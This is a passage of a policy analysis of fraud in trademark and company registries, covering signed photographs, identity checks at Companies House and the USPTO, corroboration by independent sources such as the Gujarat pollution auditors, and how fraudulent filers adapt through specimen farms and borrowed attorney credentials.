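The Indian rule also burdened honest people. A campaign group complained that the app required supervisors, mostly rural women with limited digital skills, to own smartphones, according to Counterview's *NREGA Sangharsh Morcha demands rollback of NMMS App, restoration of workers’ rights* (2025). The politician quoted by National Herald said that poor connections left out genuine workers whose pictures would not upload. The group and the politician both opposed the app, but the decision to allow more corrections suggests that errors were a real problem.

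Requiring signed photographs would also burden trademark applicants unevenly. Suppose a phone that can sign photographs costs $800. A filing firm that submits 10,000 applications could use one phone for all of them, at 8 cents each. The T-shirt firm, the kind of applicant the rule is least concerned with, files once and would pay the whole $800, more than twice the application fee.

The USPTO faced a milder form of this problem when it made electronic filing mandatory. In its 2019 rule, it reported that only 144 of 468,926 applications in fiscal year 2018 were filed on paper. It let applicants petition to file on paper in extraordinary situations and directed people without internet access to public libraries, but a library computer would not help someone who needs a particular camera.

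Applicants could instead mail in the goods. The USPTO already accepts mailed specimens for scent and flavour marks. A mailed hat would prove about as much as a signed photograph of it, and the applicant would not need a special phone. But if even 1% of the 824,000 classes filed in fiscal year 2025 came with a parcel, the office would have to open and store more than 8,000 parcels.

Origin records pose a privacy risk even for people who own a phone that can create them. Trademark files are open to the public, and many small sellers photograph their goods at home, so a record with a precise location could publish the owner's address. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA's own assessment of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information. The standard lets people remove location data for this reason, but that also allowed Golaszewski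 and colleagues to insert a false location. The location rarely matters for trademarks, so a registry could discard it. A land registry that wanted proof of a visit to a particular field would have a harder choice because it would need the location.

### Compulsory or optional

A registry could examine filings with signed evidence faster instead of requiring all evidence to be signed. How well this works depends on who uses the faster route. The table uses the same example as for detectors, with 5,000 false filings in 100,000, and applies different invented rates of signing.

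| Who sends signed evidence | Signed filings that are false | Unsigned filings that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of honest applicants, 2% of fabricators | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| 90% of honest applicants, 20% of fabricators | 1.2% | 29.6% |
| 10% of honest applicants, 50% of fabricators | 20.8% | 2.8% |

When few people own signing devices, as in the first row, an unsigned filing is hardly more suspicious than the average one. Requiring signatures in that case would obstruct 85,500 honest applicants to stop 4,900 fabricators, who could buy a signing phone and file again.

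Once most honest applicants sign their filings, an unsigned filing becomes a useful warning sign, but the 9,500 honest people who still have no device would also come under suspicion. C2PA says it does not intend to create two classes of media, but its answer to whether people should distrust files without credentials begins with "Maybe." Young and colleagues also worry that the public will disbelieve genuine material because it lacks a record.

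The third row shows the danger of a lenient quick route. If signed filings receive much less scrutiny, fabricators have a good reason to stage a photograph, and the quick route could have a higher share of false claims than the slow one.

A registry can limit that risk by giving signed originals only a small advantage. A signed original could spare an applicant further questions about whether someone altered the picture, but the examiner would still consider whether the list of goods makes sense and whether anyone sells them. Applicants could also use signed originals mainly to answer queries. The T-shirt firm would file an ordinary photograph, keep the signed original, and send it only if an examiner doubted the white background. The USPTO already advises filers who submit a copy of a signature to keep the original in case the office asks for it. Applicants without a phone that signs photographs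 could send a shop's listing instead.

Fees could encourage signing, but the USPTO's experience suggests that they would not persuade every applicant. It had raised the fee for paper filings, yet about 12% of its files still involved some paper when it decided to make electronic filing compulsory. By then more than 99% of new applications were already electronic. Signed photographs are far less common, and if a registry made them compulsory now, an applicant's ability to comply would depend mostly on whether they had recently bought a phone.

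## Verifying filers and asking independent sources

Even if the T-shirt firm sent a signed photograph, it would still have chosen the shirt and taken the picture. Without having to judge such evidence, a registry can establish who is filing, so that a real person answers for a false claim, and it can ask someone other than the applicant whether the claim is true.

### The USPTO's rules for filers

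The USPTO requires both applicants and registration owners based abroad to have a US-licensed attorney. It says these attorneys must follow its rules of conduct and those of their state bar. This gives the office someone it can discipline when the owner is out of reach. The rule fails when someone borrows or steals an attorney's name, and even an honest attorney works for the applicant and mostly relies on what the applicant says.

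The USPTO also checks the identity of filers. According to GAO, before August 2022 a filer with a suspended account could open another using a new email address. Filers now have to prove their identity once, either online with an official document and usually a picture of themselves, or by sending a notarised form by post. In January 2024 the USPTO extended the check to attorneys' support staff. Some attorneys had let unauthorised people use support staff accounts.

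Account hijacking, in which an outsider takes over someone's account or files, fell after the USPTO began verifying filers. Verification probably helped, but the agency also strengthened its login, so the whole drop cannot be credited to verification.

The third requirement is a domicile address, which for a small business is often the owner's home. The USPTO needs it to decide whether the attorney rule applies. It generally does not accept post office boxes or commercial mailboxes, which foreign applicants had routinely used to avoid the rule. Attorneys told GAO that some clients had no acceptable address and that arguing about it added time and cost.

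Between February 2020 and March 2023, a fault in the interfaces that other software uses to retrieve trademark data exposed domicile addresses to the public. The USPTO shut down the non-critical interfaces, removed the data and added checks before restoring them. It said that the exposure was not malicious and that it did not believe anyone had misused the addresses, but it could hardly know what had happened to every copy over three years. Most of the people exposed had followed the rule and given a real address.

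Identity checks add little to a bulk filer's cost per application. If it costs $500 to use another person's identity (an invented figure) and each false filing has a 1% chance of exposing the account, as assumed earlier, the filer can expect about 100 filings from each identity. The check then adds about $5 to the $350 fee. Identity checks have a larger effect after exposure, because a sanctioned person can't simply open another account and every filing under one identity is easier to find.

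### The UK company register

The UK is a much larger test of identity checks. Its company registry, Companies House, lists about 5.5 million companies and for most of its history had little power to question what people sent it. Tax Policy Associates (2023), a non-profit that investigates tax and company fraud, wrote that the registry would accept almost anything. One company's secretary appeared on the register as Adolf Tooth Fairy Hitler. The owner of a flat in Cardiff received tax bills for 11,000 Chinese firms.

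Since March 2024, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has allowed Companies House to query filings, reject them and remove false information. According to the registry's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026), a company that ignores a formal query may face a public note on its entry, prosecution or removal from the register.

The *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives the number of suspicious filings that Companies House stopped before they reached the register. Reporting years run from April to March.

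| Filings stopped | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications to form a company | 2,302 | 9,556 |
| Filings for existing companies | 8,286 | 17,241 |
| Total | 10,588 | 26,797 |

The total is small compared with the 16.5 million filings that the registry accepted in 2025–26. The registry stopped about one new-company application for every 85 it accepted. The increase may reflect better detection more than a rise in fraud, since the registry expanded its staff from 1,866 to 2,424 during the year and introduced automated monitoring. Nobody has published an estimate of how many false filings still get through.

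The registry has also removed 151,000 registered office addresses, 119,000 addresses of company officers and 95,200 addresses of people who control companies, and has redacted 77,900 incorporation documents that used personal data without consent. These look like totals since March 2024, although the annual report presents them as a year's work. Companies House's *Becoming the trusted guardian of corporate transparency* (2026), published in January, had already reported more than 140,000 changed company addresses since that date. In May, the registry's head of intelligence gave slightly lower totals for the whole period, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026). A company whose office address is removed may still be genuine. It gets the registry's own address as a default and faces removal from the register if it does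 not supply a proper one.

### Verifying the people behind companies

Identity checks became compulsory on 18 November 2025. New directors must pass one before taking office. Existing directors had to do so by the date of their company's next annual confirmation statement, which spread the checks over twelve months. The people who own or control a company, legally called "people with significant control", must also verify their identity.

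By 31 March 2026 the registry had issued 3.81 million personal codes, one for each person verified, and expected to verify 6 to 7 million people by November. A year after the scheme started, Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reported more than 12 million verified appointments. One person can hold several appointments, so if the forecast was right, each verified person holds nearly two on average.

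Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, reports that 88.1% of live companies had complied as of 11 November, and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement. That 11.4% is more than 600,000 companies.

The requirement also seems to have prompted some cleanup of the register. The registry made over 75,000 corrections to personal data after identity checks. Applications to close a company rose to 139,000 in the four and a half months after the requirement took effect, about 27,000 (24%) more than in the same period a year earlier. Some of these may have been for shells whose owners could not pass a check, and others for dormant companies whose owners did not think verification was worth the trouble, but the totals do not separate the two.

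Spotlight on Corruption, a campaign group, obtained figures showing that the registry sent 983,000 non-compliance letters between November 2025 and May 2026. The group sees this as a sign of the register's disarray, which is fair as a comment on the records, but directors who verify late are usually real people. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) describes its first three convictions, in September. All three people convicted were real and identifiable. Two had acted as directors while unverified, and the third had let one of them do so. The court fined them £80, £166 and £307, plus costs.

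Fines of that size may prompt a forgetful director to act, but they would not deter anyone using a company for fraud. Against them, the useful sanctions are refusal, removal from the register and referral for investigation. In 2025–26 the registry began fast-track removal of 920 companies registered on a false basis, and the High Court wound up five companies that the registry had referred to the Insolvency Service.

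Some owners remain outside the rules. Companies House says the requirements for limited partnerships, for companies that act as directors and for the officers of companies that control other companies will start later. Spotlight on Corruption noted in June that the government had set no timetable. A person who wants to stay hidden can therefore still place another company in the ownership chain.

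Companies House verifies directors and controllers but has yet to extend the duty to everyone who files for them, whereas the USPTO verifies the person who files but generally not the owner of the mark. A fault in Companies House's online filing service showed why checking filers matters. From October 2025 until March 2026, according to its *Email to registered companies about the WebFiling security issue*, a logged-in user who followed certain steps could see the home addresses of other companies' directors and file changes for those companies without consent. A stranger could in principle have replaced a properly verified director. The registry later concluded that the overall impact was very low, and the data protection regulator closed the case.

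### How a remote identity check works

Most people verify through GOV.UK One Login, the government's shared sign-in service, and many do so with a phone app. *GOV.UK One Login*, from the UK's technology department (DSIT), describes the process. The user first photographs a passport, driving licence or similar document, or holds the phone against it to read the chip. The software then finds the portrait and extracts the face.

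The user then records a few seconds of video while the phone's screen casts a changing pattern of light on their face. One program compares the face in the video with the portrait. Another looks for signs that the face is live, including whether the light reflects from it as it would from skin and a solid head. A printed photograph is flat, and a recorded video would show reflections from an earlier moment. A synthetic video would have to show the correct reflections for a pattern that its maker could not know in advance.

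The second part has done well in tests. Ingenium Biometrics, a testing laboratory, made more than 10,000 attempts to deceive iProov's face checker, which One Login uses, and none succeeded. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. The checker wrongly rejected 0.14% of genuine users. At that rate, if all 6 to 7 million people had used the app, about 9,000 would have needed another try or another route.

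Other products vary more. The US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 such systems with attacks of this kind, and the best accepted none of the attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Conditions also matter because the software has to work where nobody controls the lighting, according to *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026).

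These results mostly concern attacks presented to a camera, such as a photograph, a mask or a screen. An attacker can also feed synthetic video directly into the app in place of the camera's signal. The supplier says its light pattern resists this too, but the published success rate covers only attacks presented to the camera. The evidence on synthetic faces is therefore encouraging for screens and masks but much thinner for injected video.

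A forger may not need a synthetic face. Someone who puts their own portrait on a false driving licence will match the picture and is a live person, so the check depends on whether the software accepts the licence. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of seven document checkers accepted too many fraudulent documents in the 2025 round of the Homeland Security tests. One wrongly rejected only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of false ones. Another rejected over 97% of genuine documents and still accepted more than 10% of false ones.

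Only two of the seven products met the department's minimum standard for catching false documents, and one of those two accepted almost 5.7% of them. At that rate, a forger who submitted 20 different false documents would have about a 69% chance of getting at least one accepted, if the results were independent. A registry can reduce that chance by limiting attempts and comparing faces across accounts. Because the products tested were anonymous, the results don't show how well One Login performs.

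Reading a document's chip, if it has one, is a better check. The country that issues a passport signs the data on its chip, so a forger who changes the portrait stored there invalidates the signature. Signed photographs use the same mathematics, but a passport's signer is a government that has already checked the holder. One Login also lets people without such a document answer security questions or go to a Post Office, but a fraudster can choose the easiest route too.

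The security of One Login, the system behind the check, is in dispute. Computing's *MPs question security of digital ID system* reports a whistleblower's claim that testers simulating an attack gained privileged access to it in March 2025. DSIT confirmed that the test took place but denied that anyone had penetrated the system.

Even a perfect identity check confirms only that the named person exists and took part. In February 2025, Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use “muppets” to commit corporate fraud* predicted that fraudsters would recruit more real people as front directors. In March 2026 the registry found that criminals had paid people in one Northern Irish community for their personal details and used those details to set up companies.

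### Forged accounts and a question nobody asked

A verified director can also submit false documents. The June 2026 progress report describes five London companies that filed accounts claiming turnover of up to £642 million although they had no real business. They named reputable accountants and solicitors as their auditors without those firms' knowledge. The Insolvency Service investigated after referrals from Companies House, and the High Court shut the companies down.

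A message to any of the supposed auditors would have exposed these accounts within a day. Better checks on the directors' passports would have missed them, as would software that looks for generated documents if someone had typed the figures into an ordinary template. Confirming a claim with a source that the applicant does not control is called corroboration. Its value depends on who the source is, and experiments on tax and pollution have measured how much.

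### Income that somebody else reports

In Denmark, employers, banks and pension funds tell the tax authority what they have paid each person. People have to report other income themselves, such as earnings from self-employment. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen, Kreiner and colleagues worked with the authority on a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. They chose half at random for a thorough audit and compared what people had reported with what the auditors found.

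People had understated the income that others reported by well under 1%, compared with around 40% for the income that only they reported. Since others reported about 95% of all income, total evasion was only about 2%. The true figure for self-reported income is probably higher, because auditors cannot find every cash payment.

The researchers found that the type of income explained much more of the underreporting than personal characteristics did, though self-employed people may differ from employees in honesty as well as in opportunity. Many people had both types of income, and someone who reports their full salary but hides weekend earnings is presumably responding to a difference in opportunity.

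A year later the researchers sent some taxpayers letters that threatened an audit. Recipients reported more of their own income, but the income that others reported did not change, because there was little left to correct. Trademarks are a fairly close parallel. A firm's claim that it sells hats is like self-reported income, and the USPTO's audits are like the letters. Audits make filers somewhat more honest, whereas outside reports leave them less opportunity to make false claims.

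### Auditors in Gujarat

An outside report is worth much less if the person reported on pays for it. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to submit a yearly pollution audit by a private firm, which each plant chose and paid. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested new rules on about half of 473 plants over two years.

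Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the same chimneys and pipes. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings tended to fall just under the limit, which suggests that auditors wrote down whatever number would pass. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

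The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. An office that adopted only one of them should expect a smaller effect. The experiment is still strong evidence that calling an auditor independent means little by itself, since the old auditors were also outside firms with qualifications and laboratories.

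### Renewable fuel credits

A US renewable fuel scheme had a problem that trademark examiners also face. The law requires oil refiners and importers to support a certain amount of renewable fuel. Producers create a numbered credit for the fuel they make, and a refiner can buy credits instead of the fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recorded the credits electronically, largely on the producer's word that the fuel existed.

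Between about 2009 and 2011, three companies sold roughly 140 million credits for biodiesel they had not made. One of them, Clean Green Fuel in Maryland, produced no fuel and sold more than 32 million credits for about $9 million. A court sentenced its owner, Rodney Hailey, to more than twelve years in prison. Each false credit was a valid-looking number, so buyers could not have detected the fraud by examining the credits more closely.

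The EPA made refiners replace the false credits and pay penalties, even if they had bought the credits in good faith. That gave refiners a reason to check their suppliers, but the cheapest check was to buy only from large, well-known producers, which hurt honest small ones.

In 2014 the EPA created a voluntary programme of independent verification. An auditor visits the producer's plant and compares its raw materials, output and sales records with the credits the producer has claimed. A refiner who buys a verified credit that turns out to be false has a defence against penalties. The auditor is not allowed to have a financial interest in the producer, but the producer can choose the auditor and pay its fees.

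The programme did not stop every fraud. In January 2017 the EPA gave notice that it intended to bar one of the auditors, Genscape, which had verified tens of millions of credits from two producers whose credits proved to be fraudulent. The case shows that even a plant visit, a much more thorough check than any trademark examiner makes, can fail when the producer prepares what the visitor sees. It doesn't show that fees influenced the auditor, since a careful inspector can also be deceived.

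### When an outside source is worth asking

The three cases suggest that corroboration works when the applicant cannot choose the source and the source gains nothing if the claim succeeds.

| Source | What it confirms | Gains if the claim succeeds? | Chosen by the person making the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish employer or bank | Income paid | Rarely | Not for this purpose |
| Gujarat auditor, old rules | Pollution readings | Yes, by keeping a client | Yes |
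| Gujarat auditor, new rules | Pollution readings | No | No |
| Fuel credit auditor | Fuel produced | Yes, through fees | Usually |
| Agent who verifies UK directors | Identity | Yes, through fees | Yes |
| US attorney for a foreign applicant | That the claims have a basis | Yes, through fees | Yes |

The Danish employer more than meets the test, because it normally deducts wages from its taxable profit and so has a reason to report them in full. A source whose interest is opposed to the filer's is better than an indifferent one. This protection disappears if the employer and employee agree on a cash wage that neither reports.

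The last two rows suggest a problem for the registries. By March 2026, accountants, company formation agents and others had verified 783,000 of the people on the UK register, about a fifth of the total. These agents must have a British anti-money-laundering supervisor, and by then the registry had ended the status of 56 and suspended 74. Supervision makes them more reliable than the old Gujarat auditors, but the customer still chooses and pays the agent. The registry could adapt the Gujarat approach at modest cost by rechecking a random sample of the people each agent has verified.

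### Who could confirm that the firm sells hats

A trademark registry could ask several sources about the T-shirt firm's hats. An online marketplace knows whether and when it delivered any to American buyers. A warehouse that packs the firm's orders has handled the hats and can see the label. Either could answer a narrow question, such as whether it shipped at least one hat under this name to a customer in another state before the filing date. Neither has much reason to lie for one small seller, though a marketplace that encourages its sellers to register trademarks has some interest in their success.

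Customs records are more independent but less useful. A declaration usually gives the type, quantity and value of the goods but not the brand, so it could show that the firm had imported hats but not whose brand they carried. A firm that sews its hats in Ohio would have no customs record of them. Tax records show revenue but rarely products, and the law keeps them confidential.

The applicant should not choose who confirms its sales. It could list every place where it sells, and the examiner could choose one to ask, much as an audit examiner chooses which goods to ask about. This would catch the many filers whose product does not exist, however good their image generator. It would not catch a filer who buys a few of its own hats through a real marketplace, since the marketplace would truthfully confirm the sale.

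The main burden is staff time. If one inquiry takes half an hour, checking all of the roughly 824,000 classes filed in a year would take 412,000 hours, or about 240 full-time staff. Checking the most suspicious 5% would take 12. If the source took a month to reply, an honest applicant in that 5% would wait about five and a half months for a first review instead of four and a half. A marketplace that answered automatically would reduce both the staff time and the wait, but it would have to agree to do so, and Congress might have to require it.

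Privacy needs as much care, because sales figures can be valuable to competitors and trademark files are public. A yes-or-no answer would reveal little, and the USPTO could keep the source's name out of the public file. It could also avoid storing the underlying records, a sensible precaution given that it exposed applicants' home addresses for three years.

The registry may find no independent records for some honest sellers. A person who sells hats for cash at a weekend market may have no marketplace account, warehouse or customs record, and the church that sold two hats might have had only a receipt book. If the registry treated a missing confirmation as proof of fraud, it would refuse the businesses with the fewest records. It should instead ask further questions, perhaps of the market's organiser.

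## How fraudulent filers respond to new controls

A check that stops one kind of false filing gives the filer a reason to try another. The US trademark register is a good place to look for this because the USPTO introduced its controls one at a time and described the abuses it found after each. The table separates cases in which officials have explained the filers' motive from those in which an abuse simply followed a new control.

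| Control | What came to light afterwards | Evidence that the control caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of altered photographs, a mailbox for tips (March 2018), an examiners' guide (July 2019) | Specimen farms | Partial: officials link fake storefronts to image checks |
| The same controls | Falsified invoices (August and December 2022) | Order in time only |
| US attorney rule (3 August 2019) | Borrowed or misused attorney credentials | Officials state the motive |
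| Identity checks on account holders (6 August 2022) | Misuse of accounts for attorneys' staff | Officials state the motive, but some misuse may be older |
| Identity checks on staff accounts (20 January 2024) | Payments to attorneys to sponsor and verify outsiders | Officials state the motive; the timing is unclear |

None of these cases has a comparison group, such as filers the new control did not affect, so nobody can measure how much of the later abuse each control caused.

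### From pasted logos to shops that sell nothing

The first controls changed little. Almost a year after the USPTO opened its mailbox for tips about copied images, Aidan Murray, writing for JIPEL, a New York University law journal, searched recent applications from Shenzhen and found many fake specimens that still used pasted logos. One, for the mark TENTKING, showed a tent that a reverse image search traced to the Coleman brand. Murray calculated that, with Shenzhen's subsidy, each registration still brought a profit of $463 to $513. As long as pasted logos succeeded often enough to be profitable, filers had little reason to learn a new method.

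A specimen farm is a website that makes pasted logos more convincing. According to USPTO's *Third parties can challenge applications or registrations with invalid specimens*, a filing firm applies to register marks, often nonsense words, for mass-produced goods such as eyeglasses, toys or hand tools. It then builds a website, which may display hundreds of products, and gives each mark its own product page showing a picture of the goods with the mark added digitally. The firm submits these pages as specimens, and a page can look genuine to an examiner who sees only that one.

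The office publishes a list of features that are unusual in real shops:

- The contact page gives only "USA" as a location, or the phone number is too short or an obvious placeholder.
- Links lead to blank or unfinished pages, or the homepage does not open when a visitor shortens a product's web address.
- The site mixes products and brands in no order, and every product has the same typeface, sometimes with misspellings or awkward wording.
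- Product descriptions are missing, repeat one another or do not match the pictures.
- Pictures come from well-known sellers' listings, or other goods on the page carry marks in odd places.
- Prices or discounts are unusual, nobody can buy the product, or it is not on sale in US dollars.

The USPTO estimates that specimen farms supported "potentially tens of thousands" of registrations, but it does not explain the figure. Thirty thousand would be about 1% of the register. Far more registrations, about a million, may include an unused item, but those usually have some real goods behind them, while the ones supported by specimen farms probably have none. Some of the specimen-farm registrations are for sale on auction sites, and the office has warned buyers about them.

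The best evidence that controls drove filers to build fake online storefronts is that USPTO officials told GAO the storefronts defeated their image-analysis software. But the office had only explored using the software, so many filers may not have known about it. Filers more likely reacted to refusals, which come with reasons. Since February 2020, web-page specimens have also had to include a URL, which may have encouraged filers to build sites that an examiner could open.

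Some specimen farms may have existed for years before the USPTO found them. In its 2024 notice on directed audits, the office wrote that it had discovered specimen farms since the new cancellation procedures began in 2021. Those procedures let staff examine whether a registered mark was in use, which may be how they found older sites. In the 2017 clothing sample, 55 of the 365 applications already relied on a screenshot of an online shop. Many of those shops were presumably real, but nobody has checked how many were not.

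The evidence that filers turned to fake invoices in response to controls is weaker. Two show cause orders in 2022 cited falsified invoices, and fabricating one is a natural next step because an examiner who doubts a photograph can ask for proof of sales. GAO's account does not show that these filers had previously used pasted logos and switched.

### Borrowed attorneys and sponsored accounts

Filers found ways around the attorney rule within weeks. In written answers to a Senate committee, Beebe and Fromer (2020) cited press reports that the rule had reduced fraudulent applications. They also attached a September 2019 article, published less than two months after the rule took effect, with numerous examples of suspicious specimens filed since then. They concluded that foreign filers were borrowing American attorneys' credentials or finding attorneys willing to file for them. The rule seems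 to have deterred some filers and raised costs for the rest.

According to the USPTO's *Foreign filing firms improperly soliciting U.S.-licensed attorneys*, firms pay attorneys for the use of their names and bar details, or take them without permission, "to get around" the rule that foreign applicants must have a U.S.-licensed attorney. The office reproduces an email that asks an attorney to take over 300 applications. At a hypothetical fee of $3,000, the rule would add $10 to the cost of each application. Mondaq's *Trademark Scam Series 2 Attorney Credential Spoofing* reports that when the USPTO began to require bar numbers, filers contacted attorneys on LinkedIn and offered to rent their credentials. Seller Growth also contracted with American attorneys to avoid the rule, according to Mondaq's *USPTO Terminates Over 50000 Trademark Applications and Registrations*.

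The closest thing to direct proof that fraudulent filers respond to controls is one filer's reaction to one objection. When an examiner challenged the California mailbox used by the Shenzhen firm Huanyee, the firm would swap it for one in Colorado.

The next gap was in the account system, where the USPTO began verifying the identity of owners and attorneys in August 2022 but did not check the support staff whom attorneys sponsored. On 16 September, it suspended several sponsored accounts for breaking its rules. USPTO's *Requiring Identity Verification for Attorney-Sponsored Accounts* (2023) describes an attorney who had sponsored more than 30 accounts for people the attorney did not directly supervise. Foreign agents who filed thousands of applications appeared to share many of the sponsored accounts. Anyone who lost such an account could open another with unverified details, sometimes with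 the same attorney as sponsor.

Six weeks is very little time for filers to find a gap and for the office to investigate them, so some of the abuse probably began before the identity checks. The office does say, however, that firms pay for sponsorship to avoid those checks. Some of the rule-breaking was innocent but still made the filing record less reliable, as when law firms set up accounts under names like "Admin Support" for several employees to share.

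The USPTO closed this gap in January 2024. Its warning to attorneys now covers being paid to "sponsor and verify" accounts for outsiders, so some firms may be paying for this extra step. Account hijacking fell after identity checks began, and no replacement for it is known. The office could detect that drop because it counts unauthorised changes to the contact address on a file, but it has no similar count for sponsorship abuse.

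### When a change costs less than acceptance is worth

The computer science paper *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this behaviour. Its opening example is a school that wants to admit children who will do well. The number of books in a child's home predicts success, but parents who learn that the school counts books can buy many and leave them unread.

In the model, one player, called Jury, publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. The other, Contestant, sees the rule and can change what it measures, at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so moving from one to the other is worth 2. Contestant changes a feature from *x* to *y* only if the cost *c* satisfies

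*c*(*x*, *y*) < 2.

In money terms, a filer changes something about an application when the change costs less than acceptance is worth.

Jury wants to judge people as they were before they changed anything. In simple cases like the books, its best strategy is to raise the threshold by the most that people would add to meet it. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and parents would buy up to 40 more to get a place. The school should then require 140. A family with 70 books will not buy another 70, while a family with 105 will buy 35. The school judges both correctly, but the deserving family has paid for 35 books it did not want, and Jury's score in the model does not include that expense.

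Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. In their model, a spammer loses little by changing a feature such as the number of words, and ten times as much by changing one that matters to the spammer, such as a web address, since spam without its link may lose its purpose. When they simulated spammers who responded to the rule, their classifier beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming. They chose these values themselves and did not aim for realism, so the experiment supports the general idea better than any particular number.

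A rule should therefore become less effective over time if what it measures is cheap to change, and last if changing it is expensive. Pasted logos fit this pattern well. In the base example of the false filer's inequality, a filer with a 30% chance of being caught expects to make $300 per application. If a new check raises that chance to 80%, the filer expects to lose $200, and would pay up to $300 per application to get the old odds back. A specimen farm that cost $3,000 to build (another invented figure) and displayed 300 marks would cost $10 per application.

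The USPTO had checked owners and attorneys but left staff accounts open, so a filer could get around the identity rule for the price of a sponsored account. This gap fits a later part of the paper by Hardt and colleagues, in which Contestant (the filer) has several ways to change and picks the easiest, so Jury (the office) has to set a bar for each one. They also show that the time their method takes grows exponentially with the number of ways around a rule, so an office with many kinds of user should expect to miss some of them.

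The model fits less well in other respects. It assumes that everyone responds perfectly to the rule, yet specimen farms had blank pages and placeholder text that their builders could easily have corrected. The builders probably left these flaws because single pages were passing examination, so better sites would have earned them nothing extra. The same reason may explain TENTKING's copied tent in 2019.

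Stricter evidence requirements also work badly when faking evidence is easier than complying. One academic suggested to GAO that applicants should send a photograph of every item they claim. USPTO officials replied that most stakeholders had opposed the idea, and that fabricators had become too good at altering images for requiring more of them to be a deterrent. A higher standard is easier for the deserving family to meet in the school example, but a requirement for thirty photographs is harder on the honest owner, who must find and photograph thirty real products.

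Sales over a long period should be a much better test, since a filer without a business would have to keep finding buyers. The USPTO's record cannot confirm this because the office has never required such sales for registration, and one church qualified by selling two hats. The nearest equivalent is filing volume, which a bulk filer cannot give up. IPWatchdog's *USPTO Targets Removal of 10,500 Trademarks for Fraudulent Submissions, Scam Billing Practices* (2026) describes an account linked to Huanyee that filed more than 4,900 applications in 14 months, often three minutes or less apart. The firm would have lost income by slowing down, much as a spammer would by dropping the link.

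Bulk filers can still divide their applications among several accounts. The same article describes Deputy Trademark, a filing company that had submitted more than 3,000 applications and was connected to 16 accounts that appeared to be controlled through one email address. That averages fewer than 200 applications per account, which would attract less attention, but the filings still came from one small computer network. The office also has to count filings by the right party. An academic proposed higher fees for owners who file in bulk, but officials told GAO that they had seen attorneys file thousands of applications in a very short time and had never seen one owner do so.

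### Does publishing the signs help filers?

Anyone who builds specimen farms can read the USPTO's list of warning signs and avoid them. Hardt and colleagues accept that some rules may work only if they stay secret, but they generally advise against relying on secrecy because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Trademark examiners give reasons when they refuse a specimen, so a firm that files hundreds of applications would learn many of the signs without the list.

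Most of the listed mistakes come from carelessness in making the page and are easy to fix. The exception is that nobody can buy the goods, since a filer who fixes that by delivering them has at least started to sell them.

The list is legally useful to challengers because the USPTO accepts that a specimen from such a site can be "strong evidence to raise an inference of non-use", and non-use is hard to prove. A challenger can use the list in a letter of protest, before the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board, or in a petition for expungement or reexamination. But a typical cancellation case before the Board cost about $95,000, according to a 2015 survey that Beebe and Fromer cite. Petitions are cheaper, but few outsiders used them at first, and by June 2023 the office had opened cases on only about 60% of those it had considered.

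The office itself has made more use of the signs, in cases the Director has brought against specimen-farm registrations. Largely because of these cases, the number of cancelled goods and services doubled from 25,000 to 50,000 in three months, according to the USPTO's *Celebrating over 50,000 canceled goods and services*. Challengers benefit from the cases without paying for them.

Publishing the list of warning signs probably does more good than harm. A filer who reads it can improve the next website but cannot change the pages already in the USPTO's files, so each published sign puts existing registrations at risk, and only future filings can avoid it. The list also shows honest shop owners what looks suspicious, which is useful because some of them surely have signs such as an unfinished privacy page.

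The list will go out of date because, as the office notes, no two of these sites are exactly alike, but the office can keep adding signs from sites it has already acted against. The case for secrecy is stronger for the account patterns that its monitoring software looks for, because a filer who knew the exact limits could stay just below them, and challengers cannot see that data anyway.

### Applications that need no evidence at first

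A filer can also choose a route that needs no specimen at the start, such as the Madrid Protocol or the Paris Convention. According to the USPTO, case law requires owners who register this way to use the mark by the third year, but the office does not ask for proof until the fifth.

GAO's audit data show no move to these routes, but they cover only marks registered by mid-2018, before the attorney rule. Madrid registrations made up 18.6% of random audits in fiscal year 2018 and 11.1% in the first nine months of fiscal year 2023. Audits cover only older registrations, so any later shift would have begun to appear in them only recently.

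The other route is the intent-to-use application. In November 2026, Law360's *AI, Bulk TM Apps Might Be Spurring Intent-To-Use Increase* reported that the share of applications filed this way had risen over the previous two years. Attorneys saw the rise as a hint that AI tools were becoming more common in trademark work and that lawyers were filing many applications at once to see which would succeed.

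Neither practice is fraud in itself. A company that has not chosen between five names for a new drink may honestly intend to use whichever one the office allows. The declaration of intent to use is harder to defend when a lawyer files fifty names generated by a program for a client that plans one product. AI tools make this cheaper by drafting the lists of goods and the forms, though the fee still applies to each application.

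The intent-to-use route is also a poor substitute for a specimen farm. The USPTO does not register the mark until the applicant proves use, so a filer who wants a subsidy or access to a marketplace programme only postpones the specimen. The law generally forbids selling the application before the applicant proves use, except along with the business it belongs to. The applicant does get a place in the queue. The application can block similar names while it is pending, and the applicant has up to three years after the office allows the mark to prove use. That would suit someone who wants to hold names more than someone who wants to sell registrations.

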